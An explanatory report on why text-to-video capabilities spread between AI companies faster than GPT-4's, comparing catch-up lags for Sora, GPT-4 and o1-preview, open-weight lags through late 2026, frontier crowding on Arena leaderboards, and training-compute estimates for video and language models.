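# Why video generation capabilities spread between companies faster than frontier language model capabilities

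## Sora, GPT-4 and o1: the three launches being compared

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, previewed Sora, an AI model that turns a written description into a realistic video up to a minute long. Within about four months several other companies had shown systems of apparently similar quality. By contrast, rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, which was the most capable language model available when OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model for multi-step reasoning, in September 2024, and rivals caught up in about four months, roughly as fast as they had with Sora.

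A capability spreads when it moves from the organisation that had it first to others. OpenAI was the first to show the capability in public in all three cases.

### How the three kinds of model work

A language model such as GPT-4 writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then adjust its behaviour using people's judgements of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

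A text-to-video model generates video from a written prompt. Sora and most of its competitors are diffusion models. They start from random noise, similar to television static, and remove it over many steps to produce an image or a video, guided by the prompt. Bill Peebles, who leads the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that developers train the model by adding a lot of noise to a video and having a neural network predict the noise they added.

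Sora works on all the frames of a clip together. In *Creating video from text*, the page that launched the preview, OpenAI said this solved the old problem of keeping a subject the same after it leaves the picture and comes back. However, MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes whole-sequence generation as slow and unsuited to changes on the fly, and in mid-2024 there were rumours that a model like Sora needed five to ten minutes for one response.

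A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that this training made the model better at correcting its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and dropping approaches that were failing. Accuracy rose with the amount of this training and with the computation the model used on each question, so a developer could still get better answers after training by using more computation.

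### Four terms

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), though the licence is sometimes restrictive. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

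Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, researchers at MIT and Adobe distilled a slow diffusion model into a faster model that predicts a video frame by frame.

A preference rating is a score based on people's blind choices between two models' outputs. *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis has evaluators watch two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and pick one. The firm then combines the votes into ratings on an Elo scale, as used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are the models' ratings. A lead of 27 points therefore means winning about 54% of votes, and a lead of 150 points about 70%. First place led second by 27 points in the text-to-video ranking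 that Arena (2026), a public voting site, published on 1 December 2026.

### GPT-4, March 2023

GPT-4 led other language models on tests with right and wrong answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with the best models from outside the company, each given at most a few examples in the prompt. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and the best outside model 70.7%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, the scores were 67.0% and 26.2%. GPT-4 also beat systems that researchers had tuned for a particular test, except on a reading-comprehension benchmark called DROP. Its 92.0% on grade-school mathematics is weaker evidence of its ability, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data.

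GPT-4's exam results drew more attention. It passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. In a blind comparison on prompts from real users, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 150 Elo points. GPT-4 also had clear weaknesses, such as competitive programming, where its Codeforces rating of 392 put it below the 5th percentile.

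OpenAI let people use GPT-4 straight away. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-4*, paying ChatGPT subscribers got access under a usage cap, and developers could join a waitlist for access at three cents per thousand prompt tokens and six cents per thousand output tokens. OpenAI also published the code of its testing framework, OpenAI Evals, but held back image input, which it was testing with a single partner.

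OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had built GPT-4. It confirmed that the model was a transformer (the standard neural network design for language), that the training data mixed public and licensed material, and that human feedback had shaped the final model. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This was of some use to competitors, who could conclude that scaling up improved results predictably, but not how far OpenAI had scaled.

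### The Sora preview, February 2024

Sora's lead is harder to quantify because OpenAI gave no measurements of it. In *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report released with the preview, OpenAI evaluated the model only by presenting sample clips and discussing what they show. It wrote that earlier video models often handled a narrow category of footage, shorter clips or a single fixed size, and gave four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels as an example of a standard format. Sora could produce up to a minute of high-definition video in widescreen, vertical or any shape in between. People and objects usually kept their appearance when the camera moved or something passed in front of them.

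The nearest public competitor was probably Pika, a startup that had opened its model to users in December 2023. Interconnects' June 2024 newsletter article *Text-to-video AI models are already abundant, but the products?* described Pika's quality as "clearly a level behind Sora". Sora still made obvious errors. Glass did not shatter properly, a bitten cookie might show no bite mark, and extra animals could appear in a crowded scene.

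In February, OpenAI released a set of clips and an outline of its method. It named the architecture, a diffusion transformer (a diffusion model whose network is a transformer). It explained how it cut videos into small units and wrote detailed captions for its training footage, and it cited 32 earlier papers. It left out "model and implementation details" and would not say where the footage came from. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024), the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, would say only that it was "publicly available data" when reporters pressed her a month later, and the chief operating officer avoided the question two months after that.

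Hardly anyone could use Sora at first. OpenAI gave access to red teamers, who probe a system for possible harms, and to some artists and filmmakers. Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024) cited a spokesperson as saying that the company had no plans for a broad release soon. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, the artists eventually numbered in the hundreds and came from more than 60 countries. The public got access on 9 December 2024, when OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced a faster version, Sora Turbo, with clips of at most 20 seconds. (OpenAI closed the product in April 2026.) So the companies that followed in the spring and summer of 2024 could study the public clips, but they had no open service from which to collect Sora's outputs in bulk, as they had had for GPT-4 within weeks.

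Sora and GPT-4 also launched at different stages of development. Sora's developers called it "the GPT-1 of video" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale*), referring to OpenAI's first language model, a small one from 2018. If they were right, comparing Sora with GPT-4 means comparing the first generation of one line of models with the fourth of another, and that alone may explain some of the difference in how fast the capabilities spread.

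### o1-preview, September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI published results for two models and released the weaker one. The table shows OpenAI's figures for both, alongside those for GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, and GPQA Diamond is a set of expert-level science questions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview (released) | o1 (announced) |
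|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

On GPQA Diamond, o1 was also the first model to outscore the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited. People preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

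Competitors were already working on reasoning. Fortune (2024) noted on launch day that Anthropic and Google had both advertised their models' reasoning skills. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, Anthropic's model had been producing hidden "thinking" text for some months, although o1 took the idea much further.

Paying ChatGPT users could try o1-preview immediately, with a limit of 30 messages a week that rose to 50 within days (OpenAI, 2024, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*). The model could not yet browse the web or accept files. OpenAI attributed its gains to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which gave rivals a direction to pursue, but it did not publish the algorithm or the training data. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary, so rivals could collect o1-preview's answers but not the full reasoning behind them.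 Its stated reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor the unedited reasoning, and "competitive advantage".

### The companies that followed

In video, the main followers were these:

- Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 600 million active users by the count of Yang (2024), in *China Report*, announced its model Kling on 6 June 2024. Kuaishou (2024) advertised clips of up to two minutes and took applications for a trial from users in China.
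- Runway, an American startup that already had a video model called Gen-2, announced its successor on 17 June 2024, in a post by Germanidis (2024), *Introducing Gen-3 Alpha*.
- Luma, another American startup, released Dream Machine the same month and let anyone sign up. Interconnects placed it about half a tier below Sora.
- Google presented Veo in May 2024, with 1080p clips "beyond a minute" according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2024* (2024). Veo drew on a string of older Google video models, as VentureBeat's *Google takes on OpenAI's Sora with stunning new generative AI video platform* points out, and at first only selected creators could use it.
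- ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, makes the Seedance models and held first place in Arena's ranking in May 2026.
- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Wan models.
- MiniMax, an AI company from Shanghai, makes H3, the highest-rated open model in Arena's December 2026 ranking.

In language there were four:

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes the Claude models.
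- Google had the PaLM models when GPT-4 came out and later replaced them with Gemini.
- Meta, the parent of Facebook, released its Llama models with open weights.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

### The argument to be tested

The usual explanation of why video generation spread faster than GPT-4's abilities has five premises. It must also account for o1, whose abilities spread about as fast as video generation even though OpenAI kept the model's training method and raw reasoning secret.

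1. Compute: a model of Sora's quality took far less training compute than a leading language model, as Interconnects inferred in June 2024 from the number of companies that had already built one.
2. Method: the diffusion transformer was in the published literature before Sora appeared, whereas the leading language developers kept their training methods secret.
3. Data: video is so plentiful that a company entering the market could find enough of it to train on.
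4. Evaluation: people judge video by looking at short clips, a loose test that a rival can pass without being equal.
5. Entrants: many companies with enough money to train a video model entered the market at about the same time.

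## How long rivals took, and how the answer depends on the clock

The five premises explain a difference in speed, and how large that difference is depends on how one measures it. The usual measure is the catch-up lag. This is the time from a stated starting event at the first mover (the organisation that first shows a capability in public) to the first rival that passes a stated test of equality:

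catch-up lag = date on which the first rival passes the test − date of the starting event

The lag is negative if a rival passes the test before the starting event. Anyone who quotes a lag has made three choices, often without stating them:

- The starting event can be the first public demonstration, the public release or the publication of the method. OpenAI showed and released GPT-4 on the same day. It showed Sora almost ten months before it released it.
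- The test of equality can be a benchmark score, a place in a ranking of people's votes, or an observer's impression of some clips. A harder test gives a longer lag.
- The followers can be all rivals, or only those that release open weights. The first rival of any kind ends the period in which one company stands alone. The first open-weight model puts the capability in the hands of anyone with enough hardware. A related measure is the number of firms at the frontier on a given date.

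### Imitation and parallel development

The meaning of a four-month lag depends on when the rival started work. If it started after the first mover's demonstration, four months is the time it took to imitate. If it started earlier, the two companies were developing in parallel, four months is the gap between their projects, and the demonstration may have made little difference. Secrecy does little to slow a parallel developer, because it already has its own method.

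Runway, Pika and Google were working on video generation in parallel with OpenAI, and all three had video models before the Sora preview. Axios headlined its report on the preview "OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts". The launch dates of Kling and Dream Machine do not show whether Kuaishou and Luma started developing them before or after February 2024.

Reasoning models had a similar history. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that every major lab was publishing research on test-time compute (the computation a model uses while it answers) by mid-2024, some months before o1-preview. But it also says that labs usually imitate each other. One lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out what it did and replicate it. Both accounts can be true of a company that was already working on reasoning and changed direction after seeing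 o1.

Google was also training large language models before GPT-4 came out, but no one, including Google, matched GPT-4 for about a year. Companies were working in parallel in all three cases, so parallel work alone cannot explain why one lag was so much longer than the other two.

### The three cases, with dates

The table gives two figures for each lag, one counted from the day OpenAI first showed the model and the other from the day OpenAI released it to the public. The dates for the language models come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

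| OpenAI's model | Rival's model | Rival's date | Lag from first showing | Lag from public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (preview 15 February 2024, release 9 December 2024) | Google's Veo | May 2024 | about 3 months | about −7 months |
| Sora | Kuaishou's Kling | 6 June 2024 | 112 days | −186 days |
| Sora | Luma's Dream Machine | June 2024 | about 4 months | about −6 months |
| Sora | Runway's Gen-3 Alpha | 17 June 2024 | 123 days | −175 days |
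| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 356 days | 356 days |
| GPT-4 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (open weights) | 23 July 2024 | 497 days | 497 days |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 130 days |

Counting from when each leading model was first shown, Kling took 3.7 months to follow Sora, R1 took 4.3 months to follow o1, and Claude 3 Opus took 11.7 months to follow GPT-4. Video capabilities therefore spread about three times as fast as GPT-4's. They spread only 18 days faster than o1's, or one week faster if Gen-3 Alpha is counted as the follower instead of Kling. That difference is too small to support any argument, especially as Kuaishou's June launch of Kling was only a trial that users in China could apply to join.

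The video lags are negative when counted from public release. OpenAI opened Sora to its subscribers in December 2024, about six months after Dream Machine became available to anyone who signed up. OpenAI was never the only company selling video of this quality, because it sold none while it was ahead.

The release clock is the right one for asking what customers could buy, but a poor one for comparing how fast capabilities spread. Its negative figures result from OpenAI's decision to wait, and would have been positive had it released Sora in February. The preview clock is also imperfect, because it starts from clips that OpenAI selected, made by a model outsiders could not test, and the product that went on sale was a different, faster version.

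There was a similar but shorter delay with o1. OpenAI held back the full model in September 2024, and Epoch AI lists its publication date as 5 December. An analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter described R1 as a rival to o1, so the gap between the two models, measured from the full o1's release to R1's, was 46 days.

One could also measure the lag from the publication of a method. OpenAI released its technical report on Sora with the preview, so starting there gives the same lag. The diffusion transformer was published well before that. Counting from its publication would give a longer lag, but OpenAI and its rivals would have the same start date.

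### What a stricter test does to the lags

Video had the loosest test of the three. Observers compared clips and judged that the new systems looked about as good as Sora, though Interconnects placed Dream Machine slightly below it. Later votes suggest this caution was justified. On Arena's text-to-video board of 1 December 2026, Sora ranks 48th of 51 models, followed by Luma's Ray2, which came out after the model Luma launched in June 2024, and Pika 2.2. The Sora on the board is presumably the December 2024 version, since voters had no access to the preview, and the difference between neighbouring places may be very small. Still, if Ray2 had not passed Sora, Luma's lag on a voting test was longer than four months.

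An equally loose test would also shorten the lag behind o1. On 28 November 2024, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model that also wrote out long reasoning before answering. If showing the same kind of ability counts as catching up, Alibaba caught up with o1-preview in 77 days, faster than Kling caught up with Sora.

Stricter tests lengthen the o1 lag considerably. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI used it to work out which model led on each date since March 2023. OpenAI's small reasoning model, o1-mini, took the lead on 12 September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until o1 replaced it and led for another 98. That second lead ended on 25 March 2025, the day Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's reasoning models were therefore on top for 194 days, or just over six months, before a competitor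 passed them. On the same test GPT-4 led for 352 days. (Epoch AI stops the count at 29 February 2024, the date in the name of the Claude 3 Opus version it tested, four days before the launch.)

Cloutier and colleagues found an even longer lag. They tested open and closed models on benchmarks typical of the period, such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and combined the results into a score out of 100. R1 trailed by 12.1 points. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

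By contrast, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put R1 130 days behind at its release, the full distance back to o1-preview. Raschka measures from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, so R1 could have been a little worse than the September models and still have received that figure.

Rivals took between 77 days and eight and a half months to match o1, depending on the test. They took four months to match Sora, which is within that range, and twelve months to match GPT-4. Video generation clearly spread faster than GPT-4's capabilities, but there is no good evidence that it spread faster than o1's.

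Seventeen models took the lead on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. By comparison, four months for video is not especially fast, and GPT-4 seems to be the case that most needs explaining.

Two features of the index weaken this comparison. Many of the short leads ended when the same company released its next model, as happened to o1-mini, so their length depends on how often companies release models as well as how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by less than one point, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way. Requiring a clear difference would make GPT-4's lead longer.

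The GPT-4 lag is also longer if only open-weight models count as followers. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4 and scored about two points higher on the ECI. If a statistical tie counts as catching up, DeepSeek-V2 caught up after about 14 months, with 125 points to GPT-4's 126.

### Open-weight lags in language, 2025 and 2026

Analysts have to measure the current lag by looking backwards, because nobody knows yet when a rival will match the newest closed model. They take the best open-weight model and look for the date when closed models first reached its level.

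In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three and a half months since January 2023, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.3 months (a 90% confidence interval). In May 2026 it found an average of four months for the year so far. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average rose to six months when they required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the leading model's.

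The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind. Four months is well within the first study's interval, and the two studies averaged differently, the first across capability levels and the second across days. Whether catching up requires a statistical tie or a strictly higher score changes the estimate by two months, which is more than the one-month difference between the studies.

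Raschka's figure for December 2026 is again about three months, though he used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, whose scores stay on a common scale over time. The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Measured to 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, the lag was only 64 days.

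Both numbers are correct. The lag at release doesn't change, while the lag on a given date grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The lag at release is the one to compare with the historical cases, because R1's 130 days is also a lag at release. Raschka's other lags at release range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December.

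Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

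Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. A lag measured on public tests is therefore too short. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks.

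The measured lag for Llama 3.1 405B varies widely between tests. When it came out, it was level with the best closed model on the ECI, so its lag was zero. On Raschka's index it was 71 days behind. On the benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, it had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than GPT-4.

### The same sum for video

No one has published a series of lags for video like those for language, but Arena's board allows a rough calculation using Raschka's rule. The best open model on the 1 December 2026 board is MiniMax's H3, with a preference rating of 1,456. Baptista reported for Reuters that MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026 and planned to release the weights within days. MiniMax released them in August.

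The first closed model to rate at least 1,456 was probably ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, from early 2026, which rates 1,480. The older closed models on the board rate far lower, with OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro at 1,368 and Google's Veo 3.1 at 1,364. If another closed model reached 1,456 earlier, the lag is longer.

H3 launched four to seven months after Seedance 2.0, depending on which date between the start of January and the end of March 2026 the count starts from. The wait for the weights adds at most a month. By 1 December another four months had passed without a better open model, so the lag on that day was eight to eleven months.

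| Open-weight model | Closed model that reached its level first | Lag at launch or release | Lag in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (language) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (language) | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |
| H3 (video) | Seedance 2.0 | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 11 months |

By this measure, open-weight models are further behind in video than in language, the reverse of what the history of Sora and GPT-4 would suggest. The result is fragile because it rests on a single model, H3, whose lag at launch is close to Ergo's. H3 also trails Seedance 2.0 by only 24 points, which corresponds to Seedance winning about 53% of votes. If that counts as a tie, as it might under Epoch AI's more lenient rule, the lag is measured from the later release of the first clearly better closed model and is therefore shorter.

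Open-weight video generation also depends heavily on one company, MiniMax. On a second leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, its H3 model leads with 1,159 points. Pika's H3 Flex, released in October 2026, is second with 1,124, and its name suggests that it is a variant of H3. LTX-2.5 Fast from Lightricks is third with 939. Without H3, the open-weight lag in video would be much longer, whereas in language several Chinese companies release open models of similar quality.

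### How many firms are at the frontier

A lag only measures how long the first follower took, so it leaves out how many others came later. Four months after the Sora preview, Google, Kuaishou, Luma and Runway had all shown competing systems, whereas nobody had caught up with GPT-4 on the ECI four months after its release.

The contrast still seems to hold at the end of 2026. Seven firms have a model in the top ten of Arena's video ranking of 1 December: Google, Kuaishou, xAI, ByteDance, Alibaba, Meta and SkyReels. Two more, MiniMax and the maker of FLUX 3 Video, are two points below tenth place. In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, three firms, Google, Meta and Anthropic, hold all of the top fifteen places.

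However, a top ten is a crude way to count firms because it ranks models. Anthropic has six of the ten places in text, several of them with older versions of Claude, which leaves fewer places for competitors. Another method is to count the firms whose best model is within 50 points of the leader, a gap at which the leader wins about 57% of votes. The figures for text and for front-end web development (writing the visible part of websites) come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and cover 9 to 15 November.

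| | Video | Text | Front-end development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the top ten | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Points between first and tenth place | 83 | 29 | 134 |
| Firms within 50 points of the leader | 2 | at least 6 | 1 |

The order changes completely. In video, only Google and Kuaishou are within 50 points of the leader. In text, at least six firms are, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which are 39 to 44 points behind. Widening the band to 60 points raises the video count to four, so the result depends on the cutoff.

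IT之家 warns against comparing scores from different boards, and the column for front-end development shows why. Both it and the text column rank language models, but how crowded the frontier looks depends on the task. Arena's text board ranks models on everyday chat, where people now like many models' answers about equally. Front-end development is harder, and Anthropic is the only company within 50 points of the top. The best Chinese model there is 151 points behind the leader, and OpenAI, which is absent from the text top ten, has the fifth-placed model.

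The safest reading is that many firms can make good video models, but by late 2026 the best of them were not equally good. The top ten included seven firms, which supports the claim that video generation spread widely but not the stronger claim that nobody has a lead.

### Models that labs have not released

All of these lags are based on the dates when companies showed or released their models, but companies often have better models than the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own estimates, and gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding a model back.

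The lag between two companies' private capabilities is the public lag plus the first mover's delay before release, minus the follower's delay. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in full 218 days before releasing it, so Claude 3 Opus came out 574 days, or nearly 19 months, after that training ended. The private lag was shorter, because Anthropic must also have finished its model some time before release, though how long before isn't known. If Anthropic also waited 218 days, the private lag equals the public one. If it waited a month, OpenAI's real lead was about a year and a half.

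OpenAI showed Sora before it was ready to sell it, so the preview clock starts 298 days before Sora's release, whereas the GPT-4 clock starts on the day of release. If OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the public when it finished training, the lag in the table would be about 19 months, and video would look about five times as fast instead of three. The date Sora finished training is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can make the same correction for video.

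## Whether video models needed less training compute

Several video developers have published enough detail to test the first premise, that video models needed less compute to train than frontier language models. Their figures suggest that rivals matched Sora with roughly a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, but that Sora may have needed about as much as GPT-4.

The cost of getting a capability first can therefore differ greatly from the cost of matching it later. Serving users also costs far more for video than for text.

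### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, typically 30% to 50% in a large training run. Most of the figures below involve Nvidia's H100 chip or its variants, the H200 and H800, all of which peak at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

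The other method counts the arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token in training, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations when the details are available, because this doesn't require a guess about how fully the chips were used.

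Video needs an extra term. A transformer's attention layers compare every token with every other token in the same sequence, so the cost per token rises with the length of the sequence:

training compute ≈ (6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × sequence length) × tokens

Width here means how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. Language model developers can often ignore the second term because they do most of their training on fairly short passages. But a video clip is one long sequence. According to *Seaweed-7B* (2025), a ByteDance technical report, five seconds of 720p video can easily exceed 100,000 tokens.

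Meta's video model Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 6,144, and its longest clips contain about 73,700 tokens. At that length, the parameter term is 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and the attention term is 2.6 × 10¹¹, so attention takes more compute than everything else combined.

A video model therefore needs more compute than a language model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. If video models needed less training compute, they must have been smaller or trained on less data.

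### Sora may have cost as much as GPT-4

OpenAI left the size of Sora and its training set out of its technical report, so outsiders have had to extrapolate. In Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood*, an investment firm started from the largest model in the original research on diffusion transformers. That model made still images, had 675 million parameters and took about 10²¹ FLOP to train. Factorial Funds then multiplied by three factors:

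- 30 for a larger model, on the guess that Sora had 20 billion parameters.
- 4 to 10 for a larger training set.
- 90 for video. A minute of footage has 1,440 frames, which Factorial Funds assumed Sora would compress to 180, and it halved that number on the assumption that half the training data was still images.

Factorial Funds estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it also expressed as 4,200 to 10,500 H100s running for a month. Those chip counts assume that every chip runs at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the same training would need about 10,500 to 26,000 chips. Readers who apply 40% utilisation to the original chip counts will get 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too low.

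All three factors are guesses. Sora's training clips were probably not all a minute long, which makes the estimate too high. But Factorial Funds scaled compute in proportion to the number of frames, which makes the estimate too low because it ignores the extra attention computation that long clips require.

Epoch AI gives a much wider range for Sora Turbo, the public version. It estimates an 80% chance that the training compute was between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

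Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a likely figure of around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute. This figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI classes its GPT-4 estimate as speculative, a label it uses when the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower.

The training compute figure for GPT-4 falls within both ranges for Sora, so there is no good evidence that Sora took less compute to train. Sora's developers compared it to GPT-1, but they may have been closer to describing its quality than the amount of compute used to train it.

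### What it cost to match Sora

The companies that followed Sora within four months did not disclose their training compute, so the best evidence comes from models that appeared 8 to 13 months after Sora's preview.

Meta presented Movie Gen on 4 October 2024. *Movie Gen* (2024) reports that, in Meta's tests, people preferred the model's videos overall to those of Sora, Runway's Gen-3 and Luma's model. Meta trained Movie Gen on up to 6,144 H100s and published how many images and clips it used at each stage, which is enough to estimate the number of training operations. The table assumes that every clip was the maximum length.

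| Training stage | Images or clips seen | Tokens in each | Compute, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Low-resolution video | 395 million | 8,192 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| High-resolution video | 74 million | 73,728 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The total is at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ if every clip was the shortest length. That is between a sixth and a seventeenth of the estimate for GPT-4. At 40% utilisation, Meta's 6,144 chips could have done the work in about two weeks.

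Movie Gen needed less training compute than leading language models mainly because it was smaller, with 30 billion parameters. It was trained on up to nine trillion tokens, which is comparable to the training set of a large language model.

Other developers report similar or lower figures:

- **Step-Video-T2V**, from the Chinese company StepFun, also has 30 billion parameters. The operation counts in *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) imply at most about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. StepFun's annotators preferred it to Gen-3 Alpha, but they preferred one of China's two leading commercial models to Step-Video-T2V.
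- **Seaweed-7B** took ByteDance 665,000 H100-hours at 38% utilisation, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a month on 1,000 chips.
- **Open-Sora 2.0**, from HPC-AI Tech, took 4,160 chip-days on H200s, or roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour that comes to $199,600. According to *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), human evaluators rated it about level with Gen-3 Alpha and with HunyuanVideo, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent.

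The $200,000 figure for Open-Sora needs the most care because it covers only the last step of development. HPC-AI Tech started from Flux, an existing image model with 11 billion parameters, and from the component that HunyuanVideo uses to compress frames. It could get both free, so the figure leaves out what other companies had spent on them.

Many developers build on existing models. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes a model that started from its predecessor, which had 45,000 steps of video training. The developers added 14,000 more video training steps before training the model on sound and video together. MiniMax's H3 uses part of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to process prompts.

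The file sizes in vLLM's *MiniMax H3* imply that each of H3's two diffusion transformers has about 33 billion parameters, only slightly more than Movie Gen had two years earlier, but MiniMax may have trained them for much longer.

Video models can still be trained with little compute in 2026. *Native Audio-Visual Alignment for Generation* (2026) describes a model that generates video and sound together and was trained on 160 H100s for four weeks. That is about 107,500 chip-hours, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

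Some video models are much more expensive to train. According to the survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), Nvidia used about 20 million H100-hours for Cosmos, at an estimated cost of $60 million to $80 million. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4's estimated training compute.

Nvidia wanted Cosmos to simulate the physical world for uses such as robotics, a more ambitious aim than producing attractive clips. But on a test of physical plausibility that the survey reproduces, a 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 32.6% for Alibaba's Wan 2.1 and 23.3% for Sora. Using far more compute did not put Nvidia clearly ahead, at least with this smaller version of Cosmos.

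### What it cost to match GPT-4

Most of the language models that caught up with GPT-4 in 2024 used about as much training compute as GPT-4 or more. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.0 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2.

The Grok-2 figure is better evidence than the Gemini figure. Epoch AI based the Grok-2 figure on xAI's hardware and training time, but inferred the Gemini figure from benchmark scores by assuming that models with similar scores used similar compute. The Gemini figure therefore isn't independent evidence that matching GPT-4 took a lot of compute.

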